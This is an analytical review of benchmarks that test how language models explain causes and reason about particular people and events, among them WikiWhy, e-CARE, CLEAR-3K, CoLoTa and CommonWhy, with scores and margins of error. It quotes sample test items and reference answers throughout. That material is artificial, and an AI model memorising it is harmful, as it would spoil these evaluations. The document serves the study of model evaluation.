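### How Ho and colleagues built WikiWhy

Each WikiWhy item has a cause C, an effect E and an explanation made of steps S₁ to Sₖ, which should satisfy

C ∧ S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ Sₖ ⊢ E

The symbol ⊢ means that the effect follows from everything to its left. Toroghi and colleagues use a similar formula for their why questions but leave the background knowledge unstated, whereas in WikiWhy the model has to write it out.

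The links come from Wikipedia's "Good Articles", which volunteers have reviewed for accuracy and neutrality. A program picked out passages containing one of seven expressions: "because", "due to", "therefore", "consequently", "resulted in", "resulting in" and "as a result". Ho and colleagues left out "since" and "as", which are very common but often don't indicate a cause. Paid workers then found the cause and the effect in each passage and turned them into a why question and its answer. In a second stage, workers wrote the explanation one step at a time. They could see the passage and follow a link to the article, and the researchers told them not to simply rephrase the claim that the cause leads to the effect.

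The result was 9,406 items on 11 topics, with the natural sciences the largest. The explanations contain 14,238 steps, or about 1.5 each, and nearly two-thirds have only one step. One of the longer ones explains how the use of coal power in Turkey led its population to lose 1.4 million working days in 2019. Burning coal leads to air pollution, air pollution causes sickness and early death, and sick and dead people cannot work.

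These steps make the effect easier to understand, but they do not entail it, since nothing in them leads to the figure of 1.4 million. The written explanations only approach the ideal that the formula describes. Some steps are also background facts rather than links in a chain. For example, Don Felder of the Eagles had doubts about the song "Hotel California" because it was longer than radio stations usually played. The explanation includes the fact that most songs last three or four minutes, which the length of "Hotel California" does not bring about. Ho and colleagues allow for both kinds of explanation, chains of intermediate events and sets of supporting facts.

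Some steps also supply a person's reasons, which can be guesses. The director Takashi Yamazaki modelled a 2019 film on *The Castle of Cagliostro*, which had convinced him that Japan could make high-quality films. The stored explanation adds national pride as his motive. If a model gave a different motive, such as wanting to please the older film's fans, its answer could be just as plausible.

### What GPT-3 could explain

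Ho and colleagues tested the most capable version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered at the time in three ways. In the simplest, it received the cause and the effect and had to write only the explanation. In the closed-book version, it received only the why question, so it had to supply the cause as well. In the third, a search program found a Wikipedia passage, a separate reader model extracted the cause from it, and GPT-3 explained how that cause led to the effect. They also fine-tuned the older GPT-2 on the explanation task, whereas they gave GPT-3 only four worked examples.

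Three undergraduates judged a random sample of 50 explanations from each set-up. They accepted an explanation only if it was complete and satisfying. For some set-ups they also judged whether the explanation made logical sense, regardless of whether it explained the effect.

| Model and what it received | Complete and satisfying | Made logical sense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, cause and effect | 66% | 96% |
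| GPT-3, question and a cause found by search and a reader model | 38.7% | not reported |
| GPT-3, question only | 14.0% | 72% |
| GPT-2, cause and effect | 10% | 52% |

The best-known of these figures is 38.7%. The paper's summary presents it as GPT-3's score for answering and explaining, but it is the pipeline's score. GPT-3 on its own managed 14.0%. The figure is also imprecise. It is not a whole number of items out of 50, so it is probably an average over the three raters, but more raters do not make up for having few items. The rough margin of error is

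1.96 × √(0.387 × 0.613 / 50) ≈ 0.135

so the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 52%. The gap between 66% and 14.0% is far too large to be due to chance, and so is the smaller gap between 66% and 38.7%, though the sizes of both are uncertain.

GPT-3 did much worse when it had to find the cause, yet 72% of its explanations in that version made logical sense. Ho and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty lay in finding the right starting point. Some of the failures may also have been reasonable answers that differed from the reference answer. For example, the song's length does not appear in the question of why Felder had doubts about "Hotel California", and a musician could also have doubts about a song's style or lyrics.

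GPT-3 has a different problem when it is asked why a cause A leads to an effect B. About 30% of its explanations made sense but did not explain the link. Typically it wrote "B because A", or the same thing in other words. None of the examples it had seen contained this mistake, according to Ho and colleagues, and it failed on some easy items while succeeding on harder ones. They suggest that it may simply have memorised that A leads to B.

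That is a reasonable guess, but restating a link does not prove that a model lacks the mechanism. An explanation can also be hard to tell apart from a restatement. One of the four examples given to GPT-3 explains why people can see the large, reddish buds of red maples from a distance. The explanation is that red stands out from a distance, so red buds are visible from a distance. It adds one general fact about the colour red and otherwise repeats the question.

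### Looking up the cause and remembering the mechanism

In WikiWhy, a system can often answer the first "why", which asks for the cause, by looking it up. Ho and colleagues report that a keyword search ranked the right passage first 81% of the time, though it covered only the articles that workers had seen, which is easier than searching all of Wikipedia. A neural search method that matches meanings as well as words ranked the right passage first only 34% of the time, so the keyword search probably succeeded because the questions reuse the passages' wording. Since every causal link in WikiWhy comes from a sentence that states it, naming the cause is mostly a matter of finding that sentence.

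Ho and colleagues rely on the explanations, which depend on knowledge they consider unlikely to be easily memorised. This is true of some steps, since few writers bother to say that dead people cannot work. But many articles describe how coal smoke leads to lung disease, and a model could have memorised that whole explanation and received the same rating. WikiWhy therefore shows whether a model can produce the steps between a cause and its effect, which is more than stating that the two are linked, but it cannot show whether the model worked those steps out.

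It is also unclear how many steps an explanation needs. Müller (2026), in *Treating symptoms or root causes*, points out that one can always insert further steps between a cause and its effect. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), a broad set of causal tests that includes the same task, gives an example in which the financial crisis left many people homeless and the suicide rate then rose. The suggested explanation is that homelessness greatly increases the likelihood of a suicide attempt. This only states another causal link, and a reader could ask why that one holds. Raters judging whether an explanation is "complete" therefore have to decide how many steps to require, and they may decide differently.

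### A general fact as the explanation

*e-CARE* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models can give a general fact that makes the link between a cause and its effect unsurprising. Each item has a multiple-choice question like those in COPA and a written explanation. In one item, Tom holds a copper block in his hand and heats it over a fire. The model has to choose whether his fingers feel burnt immediately or the block stays the same. The explanation is that copper is a good thermal conductor.

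The researchers built each question starting from its explanation. They took 19,746 general statements, such as the one about copper, from GenericsKB, a large collection of statements about the world. Paid writers then invented a cause and an effect that the statement would explain, and added a wrong option. This produced 21,324 questions and 13,048 distinct explanations. A filtering program replaced wrong options that were easy to spot from their wording. Language models that saw only the two options, without the premise, then scored between 54% and 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

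The best of the six models that Du and colleagues fine-tuned answered about 75% of the questions correctly, while people scored 92% on a sample of 200. The gap was much larger for explanations. After training on the task, GPT-2 wrote a valid explanation 20% of the time, while 89.5% of the explanations people wrote were valid. Many of GPT-2's explanations were on topic but false. In one item, a doctor raised the level of lysozyme in the body of a man with a bacterial infection. The accepted explanation is that lysozyme destroys the cell walls of bacteria. GPT-2 wrote that lysozyme is a chemical that a particular bacterium makes to kill other bacteria.

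General facts help people predict new cases, which a chain of steps about one event may not do. Du and colleagues give the example of a rock that dissolves in hydrochloric acid. Someone who explains this by saying that acid is corrosive can also predict that rust will dissolve in sulphuric acid. Vasil and Lombrozo attribute the same benefit to mechanisms.

But a general fact need not be a mechanism. "Corrosive" means roughly "able to eat things away", so the explanation amounts to saying that acid dissolves the rock because acid dissolves things. In another item, many people died when pneumonia spread through an area, and the explanation is that pneumonia is the infectious disease that most often leads to death. That is a statistic about the outcome and doesn't describe what pneumonia does to the lungs. A model can do well on e-CARE's explanations by knowing many general statements of this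 kind. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* points out that the text of GenericsKB, which came out in 2020, was probably in the training data of later models, so they may even have seen the original statements.

Later models wrote much better explanations. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?*, judged 100 e-CARE explanations from each of several models. GPT-4, which had no training on the task, wrote valid explanations 85% of the time. With samples this small, that is indistinguishable from the 89.5% for people. Two open models fine-tuned on e-CARE, LLaMA 7B and the larger Flan-T5, reached 63% and 66%, and some of their invalid explanations only repeated the events, as GPT-3 had done on WikiWhy. The judges noticed that the OpenAI models' explanations were fuller and more detailed than the others. That may have helped their ratings, because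 research reviewed by Müller found that more detail about a mechanism can make people wrongly think they understand it.

### Explaining links that do not exist

In all these tasks, the cause produces the effect, so a model that readily explained any pair of events would not be penalized for it. Gao and colleagues checked for this by turning each e-CARE choice into two yes/no questions, one pairing the premise with the right option and the other with the wrong one. GPT-4 had chosen the right option 84.5% of the time. On the yes/no questions, it recognized 84.8% of the real links but rejected only 57.5% of the false ones. On COPA, its score fell from 98.1% with two options to 68.2% with yes/no questions.

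Gao and colleagues conclude that the models are good at explaining causes but poor at judging whether one event caused another. They suspect that this comes partly from the training text, since people write about what causes what and seldom mention that two events are unrelated. The test is a little unfair on COPA, where the wrong option only has to be less plausible than the right one, so "yes" is sometimes defensible. On e-CARE, too, a wrong option may occasionally be a weak cause rather than a false one. Even so, a model that accepts more than four in ten false links will explain many causal links that don't exist.

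The largest test of whether models can turn down a bad explanation is CLEAR-3K. Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026), in *CLEAR-3K*, collected 3,008 questions from Indian school textbooks and examinations for grades 9 to 12. Each has an assertion and a reason, and falls into one of four groups:

- Both statements are true and the reason explains the assertion (1,177 questions).
- Both are true, but the reason does not explain the assertion (718).
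- The assertion is true and the reason is false (616).
- The assertion is false and the reason is true (497).

Liu and colleagues ask the model only whether the reason causally explains the assertion. The correct answer is "yes" only for the first group. Two experienced teachers checked 300 of the questions and agreed with the stored labels 96% of the time.

In one biology question, the assertion is that the cerebellum controls the coordination of body movement and posture, and the reason given is that the medulla oblongata controls the centre for coughing, sneezing and vomiting. The task is to decide whether the reason explains the assertion. Both statements are true, and both describe what a part of the brain controls, but the correct answer is "no", because the cerebellum would still coordinate movement if some other part of the brain controlled sneezing. An explanation would have to be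 about the cerebellum, for example that it receives signals about the position of the body and uses them to correct movements as they happen.

Some explanations in CLEAR-3K are not causes, despite the wording of the question. A quarter of the questions are about mathematics. In one, two angles form a linear pair, meaning they sit side by side on a straight line, and one of them is 70°. The assertion is that the other is 110°, and the reason is that such angles add up to 180°. The reason is a good explanation of the assertion, but no event causes the second angle to be 110°.

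### How models scored on CLEAR-3K

Liu and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. They also tried OpenAI's small GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano on a sample of 400 questions. When both statements are true, a program that always replied "yes" would be right 62% of the time, so accuracy alone is misleading. They therefore report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

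MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TP + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the correct "yes" and "no" replies, and FP and FN are the wrong ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. Qwen3-32B, for example, said "yes" to 85% of the real explanations and "no" to 69% of the others. That is roughly 1,000 correct "yes" replies, 495 correct "no" replies, 223 explanations wrongly accepted and 177 wrongly rejected, for an MCC of 0.55.

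| Model | Real explanations accepted | True but irrelevant reasons rejected | MCC when both are true | Pairs with a false statement rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 12% | 87% | −0.01 | 93% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 85% | 64% | 0.50 | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81% | 71% | 0.52 | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 69% | 0.55 | 90% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 93% | 36% | 0.37 | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini (400 questions) | 88% | 66% | 0.55 | 96% |

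Most models were much better at rejecting a false statement than at rejecting a true one that explains nothing. Rejecting a false statement takes only factual knowledge. The question about the cerebellum also requires recognizing that one true fact doesn't explain another.

No model scored above 0.55 when both statements were true, which Liu and colleagues describe as a plateau. They also report that small models reject almost everything, while larger ones accept too much. The Llama models fit that description, but the Qwen3 models do not, since the share of irrelevant reasons they rejected rose and then fell with size. The evidence for the plateau is clearer, since an eightfold increase in size raised Qwen3's score only from 0.52 to 0.55. The plateau may not hold for the strongest models, because Liu and colleagues did not test any full-size commercial system, and they say their results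 do not set a limit on future models. Their prompt also asked only for a verdict, with no explanation first.

Scores also varied by subject. The largest models from each of four families had an average MCC of 0.32 in biology, 0.37 in physics, 0.53 in mathematics and 0.58 in economics, though there were only 100 economics questions. Biology questions often involve several interacting parts, whereas in mathematics the reason is usually a rule that either applies or does not.

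### Similar wording as a shortcut

Liu and colleagues believe that the models mistake similar wording for explanation. They measured how similar in meaning each assertion was to its reason. The irrelevant reasons that Qwen3-14B wrongly accepted had an average similarity of 0.580, compared with 0.547 for those it rejected. The real explanations that it missed were less similar (0.557) than those it recognized (0.593).

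The pattern is real but weak, with differences of about 0.035 when scores within each group typically vary by 0.07 or 0.08. Real explanations are also somewhat more similar to their assertions than irrelevant reasons are (about 0.59 against 0.55), so similarity is a useful clue. For a similar model, Phi-4, Liu and colleagues estimate that similarity accounts for about 10% of the variation in errors, using simulated data that matched the averages they had observed. Similarity therefore explains some of the models' errors, but most must have another cause.

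A stronger test prevents models from relying on wording. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) contains pairs of questions that have opposite answers but involve the same three events. The answer to "Will an increase in umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season?" is no, because the rain causes both. The answer to "Will the monsoon season cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams?" is yes. One question from each pair is used for training and the other for testing, so a model that matches the test question to the most similar training question will give the wrong answer. To prevent models from learning that one phrasing always means "no", other pairs use the same phrasing with events that reverse the answers. For example, practising typing does increase typing speed during the city's budget week, but budget week causes neither.

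Wang and colleagues found that models trained to write out causal reasoning steps did better than models trained only on the answers. But adding irrelevant text before those steps lowered their accuracy, even though the reasoning and the events stayed the same. The drop was smaller for models whose training had gradually removed the written steps.

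## Explaining facts about particular people, places and events

A model can explain why Tom burnt his fingers holding copper without knowing anything about Tom, because it only needs to know that copper conducts heat. To explain why the gymnast An Chang-ok could not have voted for Choi Kyu-hah, a model has to know that An was born in 2003 and that Choi became president of South Korea in 1979, and combine those facts with general knowledge of how voting works. Researchers call this entity-based commonsense reasoning, where an entity is any particular person, place, organization or thing. CommonWhy tests it with 15,000 why questions. Its first rules came from three older benchmarks, which test the same kind of reasoning with questions and claims that need only a one-word answer.

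### Tests with a one-word answer

StrategyQA contains 2,780 yes/no questions like the one about Aristotle's laptop, and the hard part is working out what to look up. Geva and colleagues gave crowd workers a term from Wikipedia, such as "silk", and a yes or no answer, and asked them to write a question to fit. Other workers then broke each question into steps. For "Can a microwave melt a Toyota Prius battery?" the steps are to find out what kind of battery the car has, what the battery is made of, at what temperature that material melts, and whether a microwave gets that hot. When pairs of workers broke down the same 50 questions, they reasoned the same way in 44 cases.

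Geva and colleagues also filtered out easy questions. They tested each new question on five fixed models and on three others that they kept retraining on the questions collected so far. They rejected a question if at least four of the five fixed models, or all three of the others, got it right, and this removed more than half of the questions. The filtering makes the first scores hard to interpret. The best baseline system scored about 66%, but it and all the filtering models were versions of RoBERTa, so it was tested on questions that similar models had tended to get wrong. Members of the research team scored 87% on 100 questions with access to Wikipedia, and most of their errors came from not finding the evidence.

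*CREAK* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contains about 13,000 true or false claims about 2,700 entities. One is that Harry Potter can teach classes on flying a broomstick. Judging it requires knowing that Harry is good at flying and that people can usually teach what they are good at. Crowd workers picked entities from a choice of five and wrote claims about them without an article to copy from. In a sample of 100 claims, 54 needed both facts and common sense, 28 needed mainly common sense, and 18 needed only a fact one could look up.

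People find these claims easy. On a sample of 100, members of the team averaged 96.3% accuracy and their majority vote was right 99% of the time, though the team had already removed about 18% of the evaluation claims as subjective, ambiguous or not factual. The best closed-book model they tested, a version of T5 with 3 billion parameters, scored 85.1%.

Onoe and colleagues then trained and tested RoBERTa on claims with every entity removed. Its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 67.3%. Always choosing the more common verdict gives 51.6%, so RoBERTa kept more than half of its lead over that baseline without the entities. Some of the remaining lead came from wording, since claims containing "only" or "not" were more often false. The rest presumably came from the claims' general content.

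### The same questions about obscure people

Most of the entities in StrategyQA and CREAK are famous, because workers write most easily about what they know. *CoLoTa* (Toroghi, Guo and Sanner, 2025) replaces them with long-tail entities, which are people, places and things that little has been written about. The researchers took 1,650 queries from each benchmark and looked for substitutes in Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as short statements such as "Virginia Raggi, position held, mayor of Rome". They treated entities with fewer Wikidata statements as more obscure. For example, a question about whether Barack Obama and François Mitterrand could have met while both were presidents became one about whether Liau Hiok-hian and Virginia Raggi could have met while both were council members.

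Every model did much worse on the new versions. These are the scores when models wrote out their reasoning but had no worked examples to follow:

| Model | StrategyQA questions | Obscure versions | CREAK claims | Obscure versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 88% | 67% | 93% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 64% | 92% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 52% | 93% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73% | 52% | 92% | 66% |
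| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 50% | 84% | 42% |

With two possible verdicts, the fall is steeper than it looks. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its score is then k + (1 − k)/2, so

k = 2 × score − 1

For o1 on the StrategyQA questions, k falls from 76% to 34%. The estimate is rough, but it is fair to assume that o1 guesses when it doesn't know the answer, because it gave a verdict on 97% of the obscure questions. Llama scored 42% on the obscure claims, which is below chance, because it declined to judge 29% of them. It was right about 59% of the rest.

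The drop probably has other causes besides obscurity. Toroghi and colleagues also reworded vague claims, so that "All nuns act in holy ways" became a claim about whether Léocadie Gascoin considered her job holy. They made some questions harder, for example by identifying a city through a person born there instead of naming it, which requires the model to recall another fact and take another reasoning step.

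### From rules to 15,000 questions

Every question in WikiWhy comes from a sentence that states the cause, so a model may have read the answer. To avoid this problem, Toroghi and colleagues built CommonWhy by starting from general rules and then adding particular people. Hardly anyone has written about the resulting questions, such as why a particular gymnast could not have voted for a particular president.

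Toroghi and colleagues began by collecting rules by hand from StrategyQA, CREAK and CoLoTa. One was that a person from country C needs no visa to visit a museum in country C. They gave these rules to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as examples and asked for similar ones. From the museum rule, it produced the rule that people need no visa to attend an event in a country that admits their fellow citizens for short stays without one. Two people checked every rule separately, and Toroghi and colleagues kept only those that both accepted.

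Toroghi and colleagues next turned each rule into a question with blanks, such as "Why wouldn't Person A require a visa to attend event B?" They filled the blanks by running a formal query on Wikidata for people, events and countries that met all of the rule's conditions. One match was Katarina Barley, a German politician, and the 2024 Champions League Final in London. They used a database for this step because language models tend to invent facts about individuals. They then rewrote the results as natural English questions.

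At this point each question had one answer, which came from its rule. For Barley, the answer was that Germans do not need a visa for a short visit to Britain. But facts about a particular person can provide other answers. Two annotators read the Wikidata facts for each question and listed every further reason they could find, and Toroghi and colleagues kept the ones both had found. They list two other reasons why Barley can travel to Britain without a visa. She has diplomatic status as a high-ranking official, and she is a British citizen as well as a German one.

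For each question, the finished benchmark stores the wording, the Wikidata identifiers of the entities mentioned, the relevant facts, the rule, and one or more reference answers. The questions require reasoning about dates, places, history, professions and sport, among other things.

Requiring two annotators to agree keeps bad answers out, but it also discards good ones that only one of them thought of. The accepted answers leave out reasons that depend on facts missing from the stored part of Wikidata, too. A model that gives one of these missing answers may lose the mark, which probably makes the scores somewhat too low.

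GPT-5.1 wrote the rules in CommonWhy, so the model already contains them in some form. CommonWhy is therefore poorly suited to finding commonsense rules that such models lack altogether. When GPT-5.1 gets a question wrong, the more likely explanations are that it lacked the facts about the person, did not apply the right rule, or gave an answer that was not on the list.

### A rule in symbols

The condition A ∧ K ⇒ E, for a candidate answer A, background knowledge K and the fact E in the question, is a CommonWhy rule without its details. Toroghi and colleagues write the full rule in first-order logic, which in slightly simplified notation is

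a ∧ ⋀ᵢⱼ Pᵢ(eⱼ) ∧ ⋀ᵢⱼ (Fᵢ(eⱼ) op vᵢⱼ) ⇒ effect

Here a is the candidate answer, and e₁, e₂ and so on are the entities in the question. Each P is a property that an entity either has or lacks, such as being a head of state. Each F returns a value for an entity, such as a year of birth or a country of citizenship. The symbol op is one of the comparisons =, ≠, <, ≤, > and ≥, and v is the value on the other side of the comparison. The large ⋀ joins conditions with "and". Read literally, the formula requires every property to hold of every entity, so it is better to treat it as a template from which each rule takes only the conditions it needs.

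For An and Choi, one rule is that nobody can vote for a person who took office before the voter was born. Filled in, it becomes

birth year(An) = 2003 ∧ year of taking office(Choi) = 1979 ∧ 2003 > 1979 ⇒ An could not have voted for Choi

The first condition is the answer a, and the others are background.

CoLoTa's formula contains the same conditions but has the answer on the other side of the arrow:

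⋀ᵢⱼ Pᵢ(eⱼ) ∧ ⋀ᵢⱼ (Fᵢ(eⱼ) op vᵢⱼ) ⇒ a

There, a is the verdict "true" or "false". CoLoTa questions therefore call for deduction, and CommonWhy questions for abduction.

The arrow in both formulas allows no exceptions, but everyday rules nearly always have some. For example, a woman may have given up her citizenship of the country she comes from, and she might then need a visa to visit a museum there. The two people who approved the rules judged whether each one agreed with common sense, which is a looser standard than being true without exception.

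### Three answers, none of them decisive

Toroghi and colleagues call the answers in CommonWhy causes, but the word fits badly, as the An Chang-ok question shows. A common test for a cause, in law and in everyday argument, is whether the effect would have happened without it. For example, frost was a cause of a burst pipe if the pipe would not have burst without the frost. The table applies this "but for" test to the three listed answers for An, which concern her citizenship, her year of birth and the lack of a public election.

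| What we imagine to be different | What still rules out a vote | Could An have voted for Choi? |
|---|---|---|
| An is a South Korean citizen | Born in 2003; no public election | No |
| An was born in 1950 | Not a citizen; no public election | No |
| Choi won a public election | Not a citizen; born in 2003 | No |
| All three | Nothing on the list | Yes |

Changing any one of the facts makes no difference. Changing two of them doesn't either, because the third is enough by itself. If G₁, G₂ and G₃ stand for the three facts and E for An's being unable to vote for Choi, then

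G₁ ⇒ E, G₂ ⇒ E and G₃ ⇒ E

and all three happen to be true at once. Each is a sufficient ground, meaning that it settles the matter whatever the others may be, and none is a cause in the "but for" sense. The third needs a small qualification. An electoral college chose Choi, so a person could have voted for him without a public election by being one of its members. The ground is sufficient only with the further fact that An was not.

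An ordinary event can also have several causes that would each have been enough on their own, as when two people each give a victim a fatal dose of poison, but this is unusual. Impossible events, by contrast, often have several independent reasons why they couldn't happen. For example, Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop because he didn't have one, and he also had no electricity supply to power it.

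A CommonWhy answer is marked correct if it matches any one of the listed reasons. That is reasonable for a test of explanation, but it doesn't test whether the model can work out how that reason relates to the others. A model might correctly answer that An could not have voted because she is not South Korean, but also answer that she could have voted with a South Korean passport. A tester could check for this by asking whether An could have voted for Choi if she had been a South Korean citizen, to which the correct answer is no.

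Having several acceptable answers also makes a lucky guess more likely. There are only a few usual reasons why someone could not have voted for a politician: the person was too young, already dead or a citizen of another country, or no public vote took place. A model that had never heard of An or Choi could pick one of these and sometimes be right. For CREAK, Onoe and colleagues scored a model on claims without names. A similar test of CommonWhy, with "Person A" and "Person B" in place of the real names, would show how many points a model can earn from the form of the question alone. Toroghi and colleagues did not report one.

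### What the models scored

Toroghi and colleagues tested five closed-book language models and two systems that can consult Wikidata. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was equivalent to one of the listed answers. Toroghi and colleagues also split the questions in half by the number of Wikidata statements about their entities, calling the half with more statements the head and the other half the long tail. Both halves use the same rules, so they require the same kinds of reasoning, about better-known entities in the head and lesser-known ones in the long tail.

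A gap between the halves could arise by chance, because each contains only a sample of the questions one could ask. With n = 7,500 questions per half and scores p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin of error for the gap is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For o3, this comes to 1.96 × √((0.6793 × 0.3207 + 0.6851 × 0.3149) / 7,500), or about 1.5 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for all seven.

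| System | Long-tail half | Head half | Gap (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.93% | 68.51% | 0.58 | ±1.49 |
| GPT-5.1 | 57.09% | 60.49% | 3.40 | ±1.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.83% | 46.21% | 2.38 | ±1.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.89% | 41.60% | 0.71 | ±1.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.20% | 43.43% | 4.23 | ±1.57 |
| KGR (uses Wikidata) | 56.22% | 62.33% | 6.11 | ±1.57 |
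| KB-Binder (uses Wikidata) | 18.48% | 20.45% | 1.97 | ±1.27 |

The gaps for o3 and DeepSeek are well within the margin of error, so chance alone could explain them. The gaps for GPT-5.1, Gemini and Llama are too large for that. Toroghi and colleagues report that performance consistently declines on the long tail. All seven systems did worse there, so a small real gap is plausible for o3 and DeepSeek, but we can't confirm one from their scores, only rule out a large one. Even at the edge of its margin, o3's gap would be about two points, half of Llama's.

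The calculation treats the questions as fully independent, but several can share a rule, so a model that applies one rule badly may get all of those questions wrong. This affects a model's overall score more than the gap between the two halves, because both halves contain the same rules. Overall scores are therefore less certain than they would be with 15,000 independent questions, though no correction for this would eliminate the difference between o3 at about 68% and Llama at about 41%.

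In CommonWhy, the choice of model matters far more than how well known the people are, whereas in CoLoTa, o1 scored more than 20 points lower on the obscure versions of the questions. The two comparisons differ, though, because CoLoTa changed the wording and difficulty of some questions as well as the entities. CoLoTa also compares presidents and film stars with people few readers will have heard of, while a head entity in CommonWhy only has to be better documented than the entities in the other half.

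### What access to Wikidata added

CommonWhy is designed so that Wikidata contains the facts needed for every question. Yet the two systems tested with access to the database gained little from it. Both use GPT-5.1 as their language model. KB-Binder shows the model a few examples, then has it translate the question into a formal database query. That works when the database stores the answer, such as An's date of birth. But no entry gives the reason An could not vote for Choi, and KB-Binder got only about one question in five right.

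In KGR, the model first drafts an answer, and the system then checks its claims against the database and corrects them. On the long-tail half, KGR scored 56.22%, compared with 57.09% for GPT-5.1 alone. On the head half, it scored 62.33%, compared with 60.49% for GPT-5.1. Checking the facts did not improve the score on lesser-known entities, where one would expect a model to need the most help.

This could mean that GPT-5.1's errors were mostly errors of reasoning, which no database can fix. It could equally mean that KGR failed to fetch the facts that mattered. If the model drafts a wrong reason built on true statements, KGR has nothing to correct. A more direct experiment would be to add the Wikidata facts that the benchmark already stores for each question to the prompt and see how much the scores rise. Any remaining errors would be due to faulty reasoning or marking.

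### No human score, and no recent models

Toroghi and colleagues conclude that commonsense reasoning "remains an unsolved challenge for LLMs". The models' low scores give this some support, but unlike StrategyQA and CREAK, the paper reports no human score for comparison. Without one, nobody can tell whether o3's 68% is poor. A sensible person might also fail some of the questions o3 missed, or answer them correctly in a way that is not on the list.

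If people took the same closed-book test as the models, their scores would mostly measure general knowledge, since few people know who An Chang-ok is. The members of Geva's team who answered the StrategyQA questions could search Wikipedia. For CommonWhy, a fair equivalent would be to give people the stored facts and ask for a reason. Their scores could then be compared with those of models given the same facts, but not with those in the table.

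The models are also old by the field's standards. CommonWhy appeared at a conference in July 2026, but all five models date from 2025 or earlier, and there seem to be no published CommonWhy scores for any model released in 2026. The best evidence on newer models comes from other tests of common sense, which suggest rapid improvement.

### A test on which models have caught up with people

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning about space, time and social situations. It includes trick questions and is designed to be easy for people and hard for models. According to the *SimpleBench* page from the research group Epoch AI, it has 213 questions with six options each, so random guessing would score about 17%. A model's score is its average over five attempts. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%.

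When the benchmark was new, those nine people outscored all 13 models its makers had tried, including OpenAI's o1-preview at 41.7%. The current SimpleBench page still shows this claim, but crossed out. The line runs through "Still Surpasses" in the subtitle, which had said that everyday human reasoning surpasses frontier models, and through a sentence saying that people beat every model, even Claude Fable at 81.9%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a browser company, reproduces a leaderboard from 8 September 2026 that puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%.

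It would be safer to say that the best models have drawn level than that they have overtaken people. Each of the nine participants answered 25 questions, or 225 answers in all, which gives a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) ≈ 0.048

or nearly five points either way. Nine people are also too few to stand for people in general.

Models with high average scores can still be unreliable on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, some with pictures. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, on repeated attempts and on closely related versions of the same task. Visual perception was involved in 73% of wrong answers, so the result is weaker evidence about commonsense reasoning in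 text.

SimpleBench also gives some idea of how the models in CommonWhy compare with later ones. On its November 2025 leaderboard, GPT-5.1 scored 53.2%, o3 53.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 41.2% and Llama 3.3 19.9%. DeepSeek-V3.1, the predecessor of the DeepSeek model in CommonWhy, scored 40.0%. Of these models, GPT-5.1 and o3 lead on both benchmarks. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra, the standard version of OpenAI's newer model, scored 83.6%. Newer models would very probably score higher on CommonWhy than those in the 2026 paper.

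It is harder to say how much higher, because the two benchmarks measure slightly different things. GPT-5.1 and o3 are level on SimpleBench but more than nine points apart on CommonWhy. DeepSeek has twice Llama's score on SimpleBench, yet the two are level on CommonWhy. Differences in settings may explain some of this. GPT-5.1 ran on SimpleBench with high reasoning effort, while Toroghi and colleagues do not count it among their reasoning models and may have run it with less. SimpleBench questions also require only general knowledge, so a model can do well on them without knowing specific facts such as when a North Korean gymnast was born.

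## How written explanations are marked right or wrong

A why question can have several right answers, each with many possible wordings, so a program cannot mark the answers by looking for a name or a date, as it can with most factoid questions. An answer may also combine a good reason with a false statement. For example, a model asked why An Chang-ok could not have voted for Choi Kyu-hah might correctly reply that An is not a South Korean citizen, but wrongly add that Choi was an army general, when he was a diplomat. Whoever marks that answer has to decide how much the false statement matters.

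Testers compare an answer with a stored reference answer, pay people to judge it, ask another language model to judge it, or break it into pieces and check each one.

### Comparing an answer with a stored one

The oldest automatic scores count shared words. ROUGE-L, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for evaluating summaries, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, skipping any words in between. If that series has L words, the reference answer m words and the model's answer n words, the usual score is

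ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

If the reference answer is "An Chang-ok is not a citizen of South Korea", the paraphrase "The gymnast lacks South Korean nationality" scores only 2 × 1 / (9 + 6), or 0.13, because the two sentences share only the word "South". "An Chang-ok is a citizen of South Korea" means the opposite of the reference but scores 2 × 8 / (9 + 8), or 0.94. These counts treat "Chang-ok" as one word.

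BERTScore, from 2020, is designed to compare meanings. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context, so that words with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. The first answer gets some credit because "nationality" is close in meaning to "citizen". But the second answer still gets a high score, because all eight of its words have near-perfect matches in the reference.

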